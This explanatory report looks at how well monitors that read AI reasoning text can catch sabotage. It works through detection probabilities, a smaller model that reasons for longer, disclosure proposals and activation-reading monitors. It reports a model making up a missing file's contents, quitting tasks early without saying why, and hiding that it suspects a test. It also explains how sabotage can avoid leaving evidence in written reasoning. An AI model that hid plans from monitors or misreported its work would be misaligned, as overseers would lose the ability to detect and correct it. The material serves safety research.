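A monitor has a good chance of catching most sabotage by the first successor, because the model can complete only 10% of the tasks without writing. It can complete another 70% only by writing out its reasoning, and that text should contain evidence of sabotage if it is legible and training hasn't distorted it.

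A 10% success rate can still matter. A model that attempts 20 such tasks without writing out its reasoning, each with an independent 10% chance of success, has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). The failed attempts might expose the model, but only if someone is also watching its actions.

Text that a model needs for its reasoning can also look innocent. Suppose an agent is writing refund software, and its legitimate planning identifies the check that stops customers from claiming twice. Leaving that check out takes almost no further reasoning, so even if the job requires a long chain of thought, the text may never mention sabotage. A monitor's ability to catch the sabotage therefore depends on how much reasoning it takes beyond what the honest task requires.

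A large gain from text also doesn't mean that the model needs text for most tasks. If a model's success rate rises from 50% to 55% without written reasoning and from 55% to 95% with it, text accounts for 35 of the 40 points gained, or 88%, but the model can still complete more than half of the tasks without writing anything. The split is measured on a particular set of problems, usually mathematics, and sabotage or persuasion may require text to a quite different degree.

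#### Mostly internal

With the third successor, a monitor would still see evidence of the hardest plans. For half of the tasks, though, the monitor would depend on the model's habit of writing things down. Harmless-looking reasoning would be weak evidence that the model was harmless. The monitor might still notice suspicious actions, or a result that the written steps couldn't explain.

This also makes a drop in flags for misbehaviour harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra behaves better, and its other alignment tests support that. But if the monitoring relied partly on reasoning text, some of the drop could be because there was less of that text to read.

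#### Mixed

If a model's reasoning improves through both written text and internal computation, a monitor that reads the text becomes less effective gradually. Suppose a harmful plan takes 12 sequential steps and a model can do only one step between written lines, so it has to write 12 lines. If a monitor has a 50% chance of noticing each line, independently of the others, it almost certainly catches the plan (1 − 0.5¹² ≈ 99.98%). A newer model that can do three steps per line needs only four lines, and the monitor catches the plan about 94% of the time. At six steps per line, the model needs two lines and the chance falls to 75%.

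In practice the lines wouldn't be independent, and a line that covers six steps might be more revealing or harder to understand. A developer who tracked only the overall detection rate would see little change at first, even though the number of lines had fallen by two thirds. Monitors are most likely to face this case, because models have been getting better at reasoning without a chain of thought, while the strongest ones still write at length on long tasks. Monitors may see the outline of a plan but miss the details, or see a decision the model made earlier and is only reviewing.

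Developers can't use the split between text gain and internal gain to determine which harms a model could carry out unseen. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) says that developers would have to directly test which dangerous things a model can do without a chain of thought. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and one based on monitoring would have to show that the model can't cause a catastrophe through single forward passes alone.

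### A smaller model that reasons for longer

A larger model does more computation for each token, so it may need to write less. If two models are equally capable, a developer can choose the one that does more of its work in text. OpenAI tested this by pre-training a family of models with compute that varied by a factor of 100, then applying reinforcement learning to each on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks.

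A small model set to think for longer could roughly match a larger one set to think briefly, and it was easier to monitor. A developer who chooses the smaller model pays for more computation when it runs and may get slightly worse results. OpenAI calls this a monitorability tax. Answers may also take longer to arrive, but OpenAI did not count that delay as part of the tax.

Using a smaller model that reasons for longer might be worth the extra computation for an agent with access to sensitive systems. It may be harder to do for the most difficult work, where no smaller model can match the largest one however long it reasons. The amount of extra computation is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend. The tasks used to compare ability were also similar to the training tasks, and a small model may fall further behind on unfamiliar ones.

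### What companies could disclose

Outsiders can't measure a text gain without access to a model's raw reasoning and a way to turn that reasoning off, and companies often provide neither. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers publish monitorability results in their system cards and use them in decisions about training and release. If monitorability fell during training, a company could release an earlier copy of the model. Korbak and colleagues don't take a position on showing users the full chain of thought. Users who saw it could report problems, but companies might feel pressure to train the reasoning to look respectable.

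Redwood Research proposes that companies also report how far their designs allow latent reasoning and communication, including a figure for opaque serial depth. A company can know this figure before training, while it can still choose a different design. Monitorability tests and no-CoT tests need a trained model, and their results depend on the tasks and prompts. But they show what the model does, so Redwood Research wants companies to track all three.

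The proposal also covers less obvious ways of avoiding text. If a model saves its activations and reads them again later, the chain of unreadable computation continues through that memory. The same applies to a group of agents that exchange activations instead of messages. The depth figure doesn't capture the added risk when models that already reason at great depth internally switch from exchanging text to exchanging activations. Redwood Research also wants companies to reveal whether they trained an ordinary model on the outputs of one with much greater depth, since the ordinary model might inherit some of the deeper model's dangers.

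Without such disclosure, outside observers disagree about why Astra's reasoning is less legible. The news site Forkast attributes it to recurrent depth, in which a model reuses its layers. Redwood Research says the cause is unclear, although the public evidence is consistent with a deeper architecture being a significant factor.

### Monitors that read activations

A monitor that reads activations could detect reasoning that a model doesn't write out. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as a reason for Anthropic's interpretability team to work on such monitors more urgently. The team is concerned that reading models' text will catch fewer problems over time. It reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

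*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for translating activations into sentences. The method starts with two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe an activation in writing, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to preserve useful information about the activation.

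Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method found cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not write that down. The researchers confirmed their case studies with other methods, which matters because the training rewards good reconstruction and doesn't directly reward accurate or clear descriptions. A description could be partly wrong and still help the second copy rebuild the activation.

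Anthropic's examination of Mythos 5 found cases where the model's activations contained information that its text left out. The model sometimes made up the contents of a missing file while its activations indicated that it represented this as wrong. It sometimes stopped a task early because of something like fatigue or a concern about running out of tokens, without mentioning either in its text. It could be polite to a user while internally representing the user as abusive. A monitor that reads only the text could have missed all of this, and none of these behaviors requires a long chain of reasoning.

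Activation monitors can be hard to interpret even when they find something. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses an audit of Mythos 5.2 in which one model examined the activations for signs that Mythos 5.2 thought it was in a test, and another scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that this awareness was connected to a specific choice Mythos 5.2 made. 43% of its transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, it's hard to know how far to trust the rest of the audit.

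The tools are also hard to use on long incidents. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in worked from about 1,300 transcripts and could not run the main model involved. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in either METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page one. He quotes Google DeepMind researchers who wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques worked poorly on large models, complex tasks and long chains of thought.
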